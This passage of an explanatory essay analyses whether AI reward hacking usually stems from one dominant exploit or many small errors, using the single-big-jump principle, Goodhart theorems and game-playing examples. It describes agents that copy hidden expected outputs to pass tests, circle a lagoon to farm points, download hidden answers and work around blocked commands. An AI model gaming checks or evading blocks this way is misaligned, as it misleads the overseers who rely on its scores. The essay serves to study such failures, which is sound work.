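# Are reward hacks usually one dominant exploit or many small errors?

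## What a reward hack is, and what it means for one error to dominate

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's score without improving the performance its designers wanted the score to track. Researchers also call it specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compares it to a student who gets good homework marks by copying another student's answers, without learning anything.

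The problem arises because designers can rarely measure the thing they want. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, as Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, and unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, stand in for working software. The proxy score is the number that training or selection pushes up. True performance is how well the system does what its designers wanted. Error is the proxy score minus true performance, both measured on the same scale. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also splits a score into a true value plus an error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the proxy score from true performance and calls the result the proxy gap.

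A step counter makes these quantities easy to see, because the score and the truth both come in steps. O'Connell, ÓLaighin and Quinlan (2017), in *When a Step Is Not a Step!*, fitted volunteers with five activity monitors and counted the steps that each device logged when nobody had taken one. A wristband, the Jawbone UP, logged 27 false steps a minute while people moved books between the floor and a high shelf, and 23 a minute while they washed and dried dishes. From such rates the researchers estimated an office worker's day: 810 false steps from reaching, 460 from the dishes, 120 from the bus and 15 from the lift. The error is 1,405 steps, more than a fifth of the 6,250 that they take as typical for such a worker. (The estimate assumes half an hour a day of stacking shelves, which is generous for most offices.)

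Nobody in that example is cheating. In CBS News' *Fitbit users find creative hacks to cheat the system*, a man who was cheating describes putting his company tracker in a sock and running it through a tumble dryer without heat for an hour and a half. This added 11,000 steps to a count that could lower his insurance payments. The dryer is an exploit, meaning one identifiable way to raise the score without doing the task. Diffuse bias is error made of many small contributions, none of which accounts for much alone. It can support hacking too, as when an employee swings an arm through every meeting to raise the step count a little at a time.

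Researchers disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which calls a proxy reward hackable if a higher proxy score could ever go with lower true reward. In its example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal value. If the proxy covers only the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, although two clean rooms are better than one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test for hacking itself, counting optimisation as hacking only if it leaves true reward below that of some base policy, such as typical human driving. By that test, the dryer owner isn't reward hacking as long as he walks as much as he did before. The wider definition is more useful for asking where an error comes from, since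 a score can rise far above true performance even when performance doesn't fall.

### How optimisation raises a proxy score

Reinforcement learning raises a score by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. The learning algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more frequent, and over many rounds the thermostat comes to turn the heater on when the room is cold and leave it off when the room is warm. The algorithm's only information about what the owner wanted is the reward. If the temperature sensor were right beside the heater, warming the sensor would earn the same points as warming the room, and the same updates would strengthen that habit. This is why, as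 Rogero argues, a hack that succeeds during training tends to become more frequent.

Developers can't measure the quality of a chat answer directly, so they train a reward model to rate answers based on human or AI preferences. People, or another AI system, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to get higher ratings. Those ratings serve as the proxy score. The chat model writes an answer, the reward model gives the whole answer a single number, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness of this method to its use of one number to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else. An authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise the rating simply because raters often preferred answers that had them. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from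 the starting model. Lambert explains that without enough restraint, the rating keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Best-of-N selection raises the score without further training by drawing N answers to one prompt and keeping the one the reward model rates highest. In an example of Lambert's, four answers are rated 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user gets the first. Suppose the first answer deserved only 0.4 and gained the other 0.3 from a flattering opening, while the third deserved its 0.5. The user would then get a worse answer than the third. A statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that drawing more answers makes it more likely that one is strong, but if the reward model is flawed, taking the top-rated answer can make hacking worse. Gui and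 colleagues add that a defect affecting only the very highest ratings can determine what users receive while barely changing the averages developers usually use to grade reward models.

### The share of the largest contribution

Suppose an error E is the sum of contributions e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. If the largest contribution makes up nearly all of E, it dominates. If there are many contributions and the largest makes up only about 1/n of E, the error is diffuse. Many cases fall in between, and the field has no agreed cut-off, though "more than half" is a fair reading of "dominates".

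Contributions can also be negative. Step counters miss some real steps, and a carelessly written test suite fails some working programs. If the contributions are +10, +1 and −9, the error is 2 and the largest contribution is 500 per cent of it, which is meaningless as a share. It makes more sense to divide by the sum of the positive contributions alone. That sum is 11 here, so the largest share is 91 per cent.

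The harder problem is deciding what to list as a separate error. Grouped by activity, 58 per cent of the office worker's false steps come from reaching, so one cause dominates, but counted individually they are 1,405 equal contributions. The dryer can likewise be counted as one trick or as 11,000 jolts. The single-big-jump principle, a theorem about when a very large sum is almost always due to one very large term, applies only after someone has chosen the list of terms.

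### Four levels of counting

The finest level is the event within one attempt, where an attempt is a single run at a task: one game, one conversation, one coding job. A boat in a racing game that circles to hit the same targets again and again gains a little from each hit. Even a simple tally of hacks changes between events and attempts. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, reviewed 456 runs by AI agents on three benchmarks and found hacking in 314 of them. Those 314 runs held 419 separate episodes, and 80 runs had more than one. (The reviewers drew the 456 from more than 31,000 public runs and included hacks that researchers had deliberately elicited, so neither count gives a general rate.)

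An answer can also score higher than it deserves because of features such as length, headings, a confident tone and agreement with the user, each of which may raise a reward model's rating. One of these features may account for nearly all of the excess, or each may add a little.

At the level of attempts or tasks, each contribution is the error on one whole run. Benchmarks usually average over many tasks, and each pass-or-fail task can add at most a fixed amount to the total. On a benchmark of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, no single task can dominate the error unless false passes are very rare.

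Types of exploit are the coarsest unit, and counting them takes the most judgement. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) is a dataset of 3,632 runs in which agents, told to look for loopholes, got past an automatic checker without solving the task as intended. Its most common category, "hollow implementation", appears in 2,243 runs (62 per cent), but one run can belong to several categories, so that figure is not a share of the error. Runs in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) can also fall into several categories. The paper records every category a run triggers, then chooses a primary one by a fixed order of precedence, so a different order could change the leading type for the same runs.

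Researchers must also choose how finely to divide the types. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses two broad classes, flawed scoring rules and environments whose bugs or omissions let an agent bypass the challenge, and describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. Zheng and colleagues use a more practical rule for their own classes, grouping two failures only if they break the same boundary condition and require the same evidence and repair. The repair is a good test of what counts as one exploit, because there is little reason to treat two hacks as separate types if a single fix would stop both.

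### One coding agent, counted four ways

A hypothetical coding agent attempts 1,000 programming tasks. Each task is worth 0.1 points, so a perfect agent scores 100, and each has 25 automatic checks worth 0.004 points each. The agent writes working programs for 600 tasks. Its programs for another 360 crash and earn nothing. For the remaining 40, it finds the expected outputs in a file it should not have been able to read, and submits programs that look up each answer in a table of those outputs instead of computing it. These 40 programs pass all 25 checks. The proxy score is 64.0 and true performance is 60.0, so the error is 4.0 points.

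| Level of counting | One contribution | How many | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events within one attempt | A check that passes falsely | 25 in each hacked task | 4% of that task's error |
| Features of one answer | The table of copied outputs | 1 in each hacked program | 100% of that task's error |
| Attempts or tasks | A task that passes falsely | 40 | 2.5% of the total error |
| Types of exploit | Copying the expected outputs | 1 | 100% of the total error |

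The agent behaves identically in every row. The reports that "no single failure accounted for more than 2.5 per cent of the error" and that "one exploit caused all of it" are both correct.

Even after we name the level, we have to choose what to count. At the level of events, we could count the agent opening the file, which would give each hacked attempt one decisive event instead of 25. The right unit also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a task gave its 0.1 points only if all 25 checks passed. Twenty-four false passes would then add nothing and the last would appear to add all 0.1 points, so splitting the credit evenly among the 25 would be only an accounting convention. The smallest unit with a clear contribution would be the whole task.

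A second hypothetical agent also scores 64.0 and solves 600 tasks, but its 40 false passes come from 40 unrelated gaps in the checks. For example, one program breaks on an empty list that no check tries, and another mishandles leap years. Each task still accounts for 2.5 per cent of the false passes. Each type of error now also accounts for 2.5 per cent, whereas a single type accounted for all of the first agent's false passes. A third agent also scores 64.0, but it solves 640 tasks and has no false passes.

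### What would count as evidence

The three agents have the same score, so we can't distinguish them by score. This also happens in real benchmarks. In one task that Zheng and colleagues examined, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same entity. Two runs received the same reward, although one built a method from the data it was supposed to use and the other downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format.

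Any answer therefore starts with a measure of true performance that does not depend on the proxy. O'Connell and colleagues had video of their volunteers for most of the activities. For code, the equivalent might be checks that the agent has never had access to, or a review of how it reached its solution. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, did such a review. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, and judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. That is strong reason to distrust the score as a measure of problem-solving. It does not show how much of the error each exploit caused, because "retrieving a known fix" could cover one route to the answers or several.

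To divide the error among its causes, an investigator has to remove causes and score the work again. For the first invented agent, deleting the copied tables and rescoring the same 1,000 submissions lowers the total from 64.0 to 60.0 in one step, as expected with a dominant exploit. For the second agent, suppose that each repair adds one missing check, and that a program which fails the new check loses all 0.1 points for its task. Adding the check for empty lists then lowers the total by 0.1 points, and the total reaches 60.0 only after 40 such repairs. With a reward model, the investigator can rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes, then compare the ratings. This doesn't always divide the error cleanly. If an answer gains 0.3 only when it is both long and flattering, removing either feature removes the whole gain, so each seems to account for 100 per cent of the error.

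Once a loophole is closed, rescoring old submissions and rerunning the agent can give different results. The agent may find another loophole when it is rerun, so its score may stay high even if the first loophole had caused the entire error. For example, Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, ask researchers to state their unit of analysis, to say whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed, and not to combine distinct mechanisms into one rate.

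Published collections of reward hacks probably over-represent single exploits, whatever the true balance, so they are weaker evidence than they look. A single exploit, such as a tracker in a tumble dryer, makes a better story than a set of small errors. It is also easier to document fully, because an investigator who finds one copied answer file can search for the rest, but has to find each of forty unrelated gaps in a test suite separately.

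## The single-big-jump principle and what it predicts for optimised scores

The single-big-jump principle holds that, for many kinds of random quantity, an unusually large sum almost always comes from one very large term, while the other terms stay about their usual size. If the error in a proxy score behaves like such a sum, extreme errors should usually have one main cause. That would be useful to know, because published collections of hacks aren't enough to answer the question on their own. But the principle holds only under several conditions, which real scores often don't meet.

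In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman illustrates the idea with a class of 50 students. Their heights add up to about 300 feet and their Instagram followers to 1,025,000, both surprisingly high totals. Many of the students are probably around six feet tall, since nobody is tall enough to make up the difference alone. The follower total is probably due to one student, a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle.

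### Heavy, light and subexponential tails

The tail of a random quantity Y is the probability P(Y > x) that it exceeds a high value x. Y is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · P(Y > x) tends to infinity for every t > 0. The tail of a light-tailed quantity falls at least as fast as some exponential.

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. For any x above its minimum value m, P(Y > x) = (m/x)^α, where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, doubling x always divides the probability by four, so a value above 2,000 is a quarter as likely as a value above 1,000. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same step from 1,000 to 2,000 divides the probability by e^1000. The normal distribution has an even lighter tail than the exponential.

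The principle applies to subexponential quantities, a slightly narrower class than the heavy-tailed ones. Y is subexponential if, for two independent copies Y₁ and Y₂, the ratio P(Y₁ + Y₂ > x) / P(Y > x) approaches 2 as x grows. The limit is 2 because either copy can be the large one. Pareto and lognormal quantities are subexponential, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that it takes some work to construct a heavy-tailed quantity that isn't.

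### Statement and proof idea

If S is the sum of n independent terms with the same subexponential distribution, and M is the largest of them, then P(S > x) / P(M > x) approaches 1 as x grows. This is the single-big-jump principle. Both probabilities are asymptotically equal to n · P(Y > x), where Y is a single term, because any of the n terms can be the large one.

If no term can be negative, the sum S exceeds x whenever the largest term M does. The ratio P(M > x) / P(S > x) is then the probability that a single term exceeds x, given that the sum does. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) includes a numerical check for power-law terms, which compares the sum with the largest term at high values.

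Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2007) prove the principle in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* by choosing a cut-off below x and counting how many terms exceed it. They measure x from the average of the sum.

- If no term exceeds the cut-off, many moderate terms must all come out high together. The probability of this falls exponentially, so it becomes negligible once x is large enough.
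- If two or more terms exceed it, two independent rare events have happened at once. For subexponential terms this is negligible too.
- If exactly one term exceeds it, the rest add up to roughly their average, give or take about √n when the variance is finite. The large term has to supply x, give or take the same amount. A heavy tail is so flat at that height that a shift of this size hardly changes P(Y > x), which leaves n · P(Y > x).

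For light-tailed terms the last step fails, because a small shift in x changes the probability greatly. Exponential terms are the borderline case. If two of them have a known sum, every way of splitting it between them is equally likely. The principle is usually applied to heavy tails, but *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that a single large term can also account for a large sum outside the heavy-tailed class.

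### Ten terms, heavy and light

Suppose ten independent terms each have the Pareto tail P(Y > x) = 1/x², with a minimum of 1. Each has mean 2, so their sum averages 20. Now suppose the sum is 100. If one large term accounts for the excess, the other nine add up to about 18 and the large one is about 82. The probability that one of the ten exceeds 82 is roughly 10 × 1/82², or 0.0015. If two equal terms account for the excess, the other eight add up to about 16, so each of the two is about 42. There are 45 possible pairs, so the probability that both members of some pair exceed 42 is roughly 45 × (1/42²)², or 0.000014. One large term is therefore about 100 times more likely than two equal ones.

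In the one-term case, the other nine terms look normal, and the largest of them is usually below 4. An investigator who listed all ten terms would find one contribution of about 82 and nothing else worth fixing.

Now suppose the ten terms are normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and their sum is 30 instead of its average of 20. The density of a normal term that lies d standard deviations from its mean is proportional to e^(−d²/2). Adding 1 to every term multiplies the joint density by e^(−1/2) ten times, or e^(−5) in all. Adding 10 to a single term multiplies it by e^(−50). The density is therefore e^45, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, times higher for the even spread. Any of the ten terms could have been the single large one, but that factor of ten makes no practical difference. Given a sum of 30, the largest term averages about 4.5, or 15 per cent of the total, so there is no dominant term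 to fix.

### How large the sum has to be

Heavy tails aren't enough by themselves, because the principle concerns sums far above their average. When the terms have finite variance, a moderately large sum can still come from many terms that are each a little high. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2024), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, describe the competition between the two. For power-law terms with tail index α above 2 and standard deviation σ, the probability that the sum exceeds its average by x is close to a normal tail plus n times the tail of one term. The normal part covers the collective route and the other part covers the single jump. The single jump takes over at about

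x ≈ σ√((α − 2) n log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. Denisov and colleagues derive a boundary of the same form.

For α = 4 and n = 100, the boundary is about 30σ. The standard deviation of the sum is 10σ, so one term dominates only when the sum is more than about three standard deviations above its mean. The table applies the formula to 100 Pareto terms with α = 4 and a minimum of 1. The figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of large n.

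| Height of the sum above its average | Probability from many slightly high terms | Probability from one very large term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.023 | 0.0075 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.0013 | 0.0017 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.0000003 | 0.00026 |

At two standard deviations, the collective route is three times as likely as the single jump, even though every term is heavy-tailed. Sums that high turn up about once in 33 attempts, so a developer who kept the best of 30 or so would mostly be selecting diffuse error. At five standard deviations, the single jump is about 900 times as likely as the collective route. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite. Berger and colleagues note that every large deviation then comes from one jump, so there is no collective range.

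The jump also explains only the excess over the average. Each of the 100 terms in the table averages 1.33, so the sum averages 133. A sum five standard deviations above that is 157, and the large term behind the excess is only about 25, or 16 per cent of the total. One term would have to reach about 132 to supply half the total, which happens in roughly one sum in three million. The error of a proxy that scores everything slightly too high is therefore mostly diffuse, even when one exploit explains why the error is higher than usual.

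### Selecting on value plus error

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, study a simple version in which the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is true performance and X is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only the outcomes with U above a threshold t, and examine how the average V of those outcomes changes as t rises.

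If true performance V and error X are independent and normal, each contributes a fixed share of any increase in the proxy score U. V contributes half if the variances are equal, and a fifth if the error has twice the standard deviation. Fewer than 1 per cent of normal values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it, so a high total is most likely to come from moderately high values of both V and X, not an extreme value of one. Selecting harder on the proxy therefore still improves true performance, though inefficiently.

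When true performance V and error X have heavier tails, a very high score U = V + X can come almost entirely from one of them. Thomas and Kwa give an example in which both have densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), and each is equally likely to be the dominant term. This is the single-big-jump principle applied to a sum of two terms. If X has the heavier tail, a very high U is more likely to come from error. As selection gets stronger, the average of V then rises at first but eventually falls back to its level without selection, an outcome they call catastrophic.

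Kwa and colleagues prove two results about selection that both require V and X to be independent. Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. If X is subexponential, V has a finite mean, and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, then the average of V given U ≥ t approaches its unconditional average. Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 and V has no upper limit, then the average of V given U > t grows without bound. Normal error meets the ratio condition, but exponential error does not because its ratio is constant.

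The proof of Theorem 5 divides the possible values of V into ranges.

- When V is very negative, X has to exceed t by a wide margin, which is too rare to matter.
- When V is close to its usual values, X has to be about t. The tail of X is so flat there that it hardly matters which usual value V takes, so selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged.
- When V and X are both moderately large, two rare events have to coincide.
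- When V is close to t, X can be ordinary, but the lighter tail of V makes this much rarer than a large X.

Nearly all the remaining probability lies where V is ordinary, so the selected outcomes have ordinary V and enormous errors.

### Why a penalty for drift may not help

The penalty that developers add for drifting from the starting model usually measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q, it is

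KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. It is large when P makes outcomes common that Q made very rare.

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that heavy tails can defeat this penalty. For any heavy-tailed Q, there is a P with an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence from Q arbitrarily close to zero. To construct P when Q has average 0, we choose a target c and a much larger threshold t, raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, and shrink all other probabilities slightly to compensate. A fraction c/t of outcomes now exceeds t, so the average is at least about c. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence tends to 0 as t grows.

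With a Pareto tail of 1/x², c = 10 and t = 1,000, the share of outcomes above 1,000 rises from one in a million to one in 100. The average rises by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising t to a million gives the same rise in the average at a divergence of only 0.00015. With an exponential tail of mean 1, the same construction raises the average by 10 at a divergence of about 10, and raising t does not reduce the divergence. Theorem 2 shows that, for light tails in general, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average.

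Theorem 3 extends the result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. Such a model could answer almost exactly as before, except for a tiny share of answers with extreme rewards. If V is light-tailed, the small divergence also keeps true performance close to its starting level. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing. They also test two open reward models and find that their reward distributions mostly have light tails.

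Other penalties are harder to get around than KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the average reward for a wide family of heavy tails, those that fall like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1. The result does not cover Pareto tails, which are heavier.

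### An error can win without having one main cause

Theorems 1 and 5 predict when optimisation will produce error instead of true performance, but they concern only the total error X. To determine whether one component makes up that error, we have to write X as a sum of contributions e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ and add assumptions about these contributions, since the theorems make none.

Suppose a reward model gives a small undeserved bonus for every confident sentence, and the lengths of answers are heavy-tailed. The total bonus is then heavy-tailed too, and if true quality has a lighter tail and is independent of the bonus, strong selection picks extremely long answers of ordinary quality. The error in their scores is spread across many sentences, each adding only a tiny bonus, but it comes from a single feature, length.

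The principle as stated fixes the number of terms, but in that example the number varies. Denisov, Foss and Korshunov (2008) study sums with a random number of terms. If the number has a sufficiently lighter tail than the terms, a large sum still comes from one large term. If its tail is as heavy or heavier, a large sum can also come from an unusually large number of ordinary terms. An agent that finds a small gain it can repeat indefinitely produces error in this second way.

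Theorem 1 doesn't identify the cause either. Its construction concentrates a large share of the error in the few attempts that score above t. It raises the probability of all these attempts by the same factor, whether they use one exploit or many.

Even when the principle holds, one term can dominate each sum without one exploit dominating overall. If the contributions have identical distributions, each is equally likely to be the large one. With ten possible exploits, one could account for nearly all the error in each bad attempt, but which one would vary, so the total over many attempts would be spread across all ten. For one exploit to dominate that total, it has to be the large term repeatedly, so it must differ from the others.

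### Unequal and linked contributions

Real sources of error differ. One exploit might be worth a thousand points and another only two, or one might be much easier to find. When the tails differ, the big jump usually comes from the source with the heaviest tail. A contribution with tail probability 1/x² is 10,000 times more likely to exceed 100 than one with tail probability 1/x⁴.

One cause can also dominate when every tail is light, if the contributions have very unequal variances. When contributions are independent and normal, each one's share of the expected excess is proportional to its variance. If nine have standard deviation 1 and the tenth has standard deviation 10, the tenth supplies 100/109 of the expected excess, or 92 per cent. So an investigator who finds one dominant cause can't conclude that the errors are heavy-tailed.

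The contributions may also depend on each other. *The principle of a single big jump*, a study of random walks, extends the result to terms that are independent only once some background process is known. In *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021), a large jump affects the terms that follow it, and the jump and those later terms together produce a large sum. A coding agent that finds an answer file early in a job and uses it at every later step would fit this model. The list of contributions would contain many sizeable entries, all resulting from the discovery of that file.

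The excess may also come from several big jumps. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) covers a setting in which exactly k large terms together supply it. If no contribution could exceed 40, an excess of 100 would need at least three of them. An error made by three exploits falls between one dominant exploit and many small errors, but an investigator would look for it much as they would for a single dominant exploit.

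### When the error depends on true performance

Theorems 5 and 6 also assume that the size of the error is independent of the outcome's true quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that whether optimising the measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution. But small departures from independence can overturn results of this kind.

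Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to their own optimistic case. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error X is independent and normal with standard deviation 2. The average of V after selection is then about a fifth of the threshold, so it grows without limit. If the error is instead set to zero whenever V lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and left unchanged inside it, the proxy is still correct on average at every level of V and becomes perfectly accurate for the best outcomes. Yet selection gives a worse result, because the average of V now levels off at a finite limit. A very high U almost always comes from a mediocre V with a large error, since large errors are much more common than large values of V. Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but it should be 1, because outcomes near the top of the range need slightly less error to reach the threshold,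 and this advantage grows as the threshold rises.

A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post objected more broadly that independent noise is a poor model of the usual worry about proxies, which is that they behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of inanimate copies of people. Similarly, a judge who is normally good at assessing research proposals can't assess one that contains superhuman manipulation. In such cases the error comes from entering a region where the proxy no longer tracks its target, and the tail of the errors seen in ordinary use may be a very poor guide to the errors there. If anything, the objection favours single causes, since one route into such a region can produce a lot of error.

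Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two cases in which the goal and the error are not independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the goal still rises in proportion to the threshold. In their heavy-tailed case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and strong selection drives the goal down to its minimum of zero. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With a minimum error of 1 and a threshold of 100, the goal averages about 1/10,000 for an error with tail index 2 and about 1/1,000,000 for one with tail index 3. So a heavier tail isn't always worse, and it matters just as much which outcomes have the large errors.

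### Training is not the same as selection

Best-of-N can roughly be described as selecting outcomes above a threshold. Reinforcement learning differs because each update changes what the model will try next. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge this difference and cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation.

Errors that selection would ignore can still matter during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad output whose proxy reward is higher than the model's current average but lower than that of the best output. Selection with a strict enough threshold would exclude this output. But training that gradually raises the proxy reward can first move the model towards it and then stall near it, so that true performance improves slowly. A moderate error can therefore do lasting harm even if it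 is far from the tail.

Because training makes successful hacks more frequent, even an exploit that gives only a modest advantage can spread through most of a model's behaviour. Most of the total error then comes from that one exploit, although no single attempt has an extreme score. The single-big-jump principle does not describe this process, because it applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution.

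### Estimating the weight of a tail

Where the principle might apply, we need to estimate how heavy the tail is, and the Hill estimator is a common tool for this. It takes the k largest observed values, uses the next largest as a threshold, and averages log(value/threshold) over those k values. For a Pareto tail, this average estimates 1/α.

Suppose the top four values are 30, 20, 15 and 12, and the fifth is 10. The ratios of the top four to the fifth are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2. Their natural logarithms average 0.59, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.7. Four values are too few for a reliable estimate, because the standard error of that average is roughly the average divided by √k, where k is the number of top values, or 0.3 here.

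The estimate depends on k, so researchers plot it for many values of k. The plot should level off over some range if the tail follows a power law, but it tends to keep drifting downwards as the threshold moves further out if the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues use such plots alongside other checks on the distribution of ratings.

The estimate changes when a constant is added to every value, which is a problem for reward models because their ratings often have an arbitrary zero. Adding 100 to all five values in the example leaves their spacing unchanged, but the estimate drops to 0.08 and the apparent tail index rises from 1.7 to about 12.6. Very large samples reduce this problem because the threshold can then be set so high that the shift hardly matters.

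The ratings combine true performance and error, so their tail may differ from the error's tail, although a light-tailed rating makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. A random sample may also miss the outputs that strong optimisation would find. Even with a perfect estimate of the total error, we couldn't tell whether its largest values came from one exploit or many.

### Scores with a maximum

Many proxy scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, have a maximum and so can't have heavy tails. Even a reward model's ratings are strictly bounded, since it has only finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat ratings as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range. They add that a bounded reward prevents the unlimited gains of Theorem 1. A bounded reward can still be hacked, because an exploit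 only has to reach the maximum.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example with three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The exploit's proxy score is only 0.02 higher than the good answer's, so the scores have nothing like a heavy tail. A single random answer has an average acceptability of 0.74. Selecting the answer with the highest proxy score out of four raises the average to 0.84, because the good answer is usually selected and the exploit is rarely among the four. With 35 draws, the exploit appears slightly more than half the time and is selected whenever it appears, which lowers the average to 0.65. With 200 draws, nearly every selected answer is the exploit,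 and the average is 0.41. True performance rises and then falls, as in the heavy-tailed case, but the cause is one rare answer with a slightly higher score.

With pass-or-fail scoring, an exploit doesn't need to outscore an honest solution, because a false pass and a genuine pass earn the same score. The proportion of passes that are false depends only on how often each kind occurs. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and finds an exploit once in 100. Ten out of every eleven passes are false. On a task that the agent can't solve at all, every pass is false, however rare the exploit. If several exploits would work, the one the agent finds most often accounts for the largest share of false passes, regardless of the exploits' size.

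If one exploit earns full marks on an attempt, a second can't raise the score further, so a single cause can account for the whole error. Over a large benchmark, each type of exploit's share of the error depends on how many tasks it works on. A readable answer file could give the agent false passes on every task, while a missing check for an empty list might matter on only one.

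## Game-playing agents: the boat race and the catalogue of exploits

Many of the best-known reward hacks come from video games and simulations, where the score is exact and anyone can watch how an agent earns it. Most of these hacks rely on one main strategy, but in many of them, no single reward that the strategy collects dominates the total.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark.

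The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as an example of reward shaping, in which designers make a goal easier to learn by also rewarding steps towards it. The first hit on a target is a sign that the boat has moved along the course, but repeated hits on the same target still earn points without indicating further progress.

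The boat's excess score has a single cause, the strategy of circling the lagoon, but the points come from an unusually large number of ordinary target hits. If a run contained 100 circles, with three targets of equal value hit in each, every one of the 300 hits would supply a third of 1 per cent of the points. (The post gives neither the number of hits nor the raw scores, so these figures are only an illustration.) Someone searching the game's log for one outsized reward would find nothing, but a single repair, such as stopping the targets from reappearing, would end the strategy.

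The 20 per cent is a gap between two proxy scores, and it understates the error, because a boat that never finishes the race should score much lower than a typical human player. OpenAI didn't measure the full error. The post also reports no run with the loophole fixed, which would have shown whether the game had others.

### A million points in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, give enough figures to work out some shares. They trained agents on Atari games using an evolution strategy. Their program makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, lets each copy play one game, and averages the 50 highest scorers into the next network, giving the best ones more weight. It repeats this for hours, choosing between copies only by their final game score.

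In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms and moves to a new level after completing the current one. The researchers trained three networks on it and tested each on 30 games. The networks' average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137.

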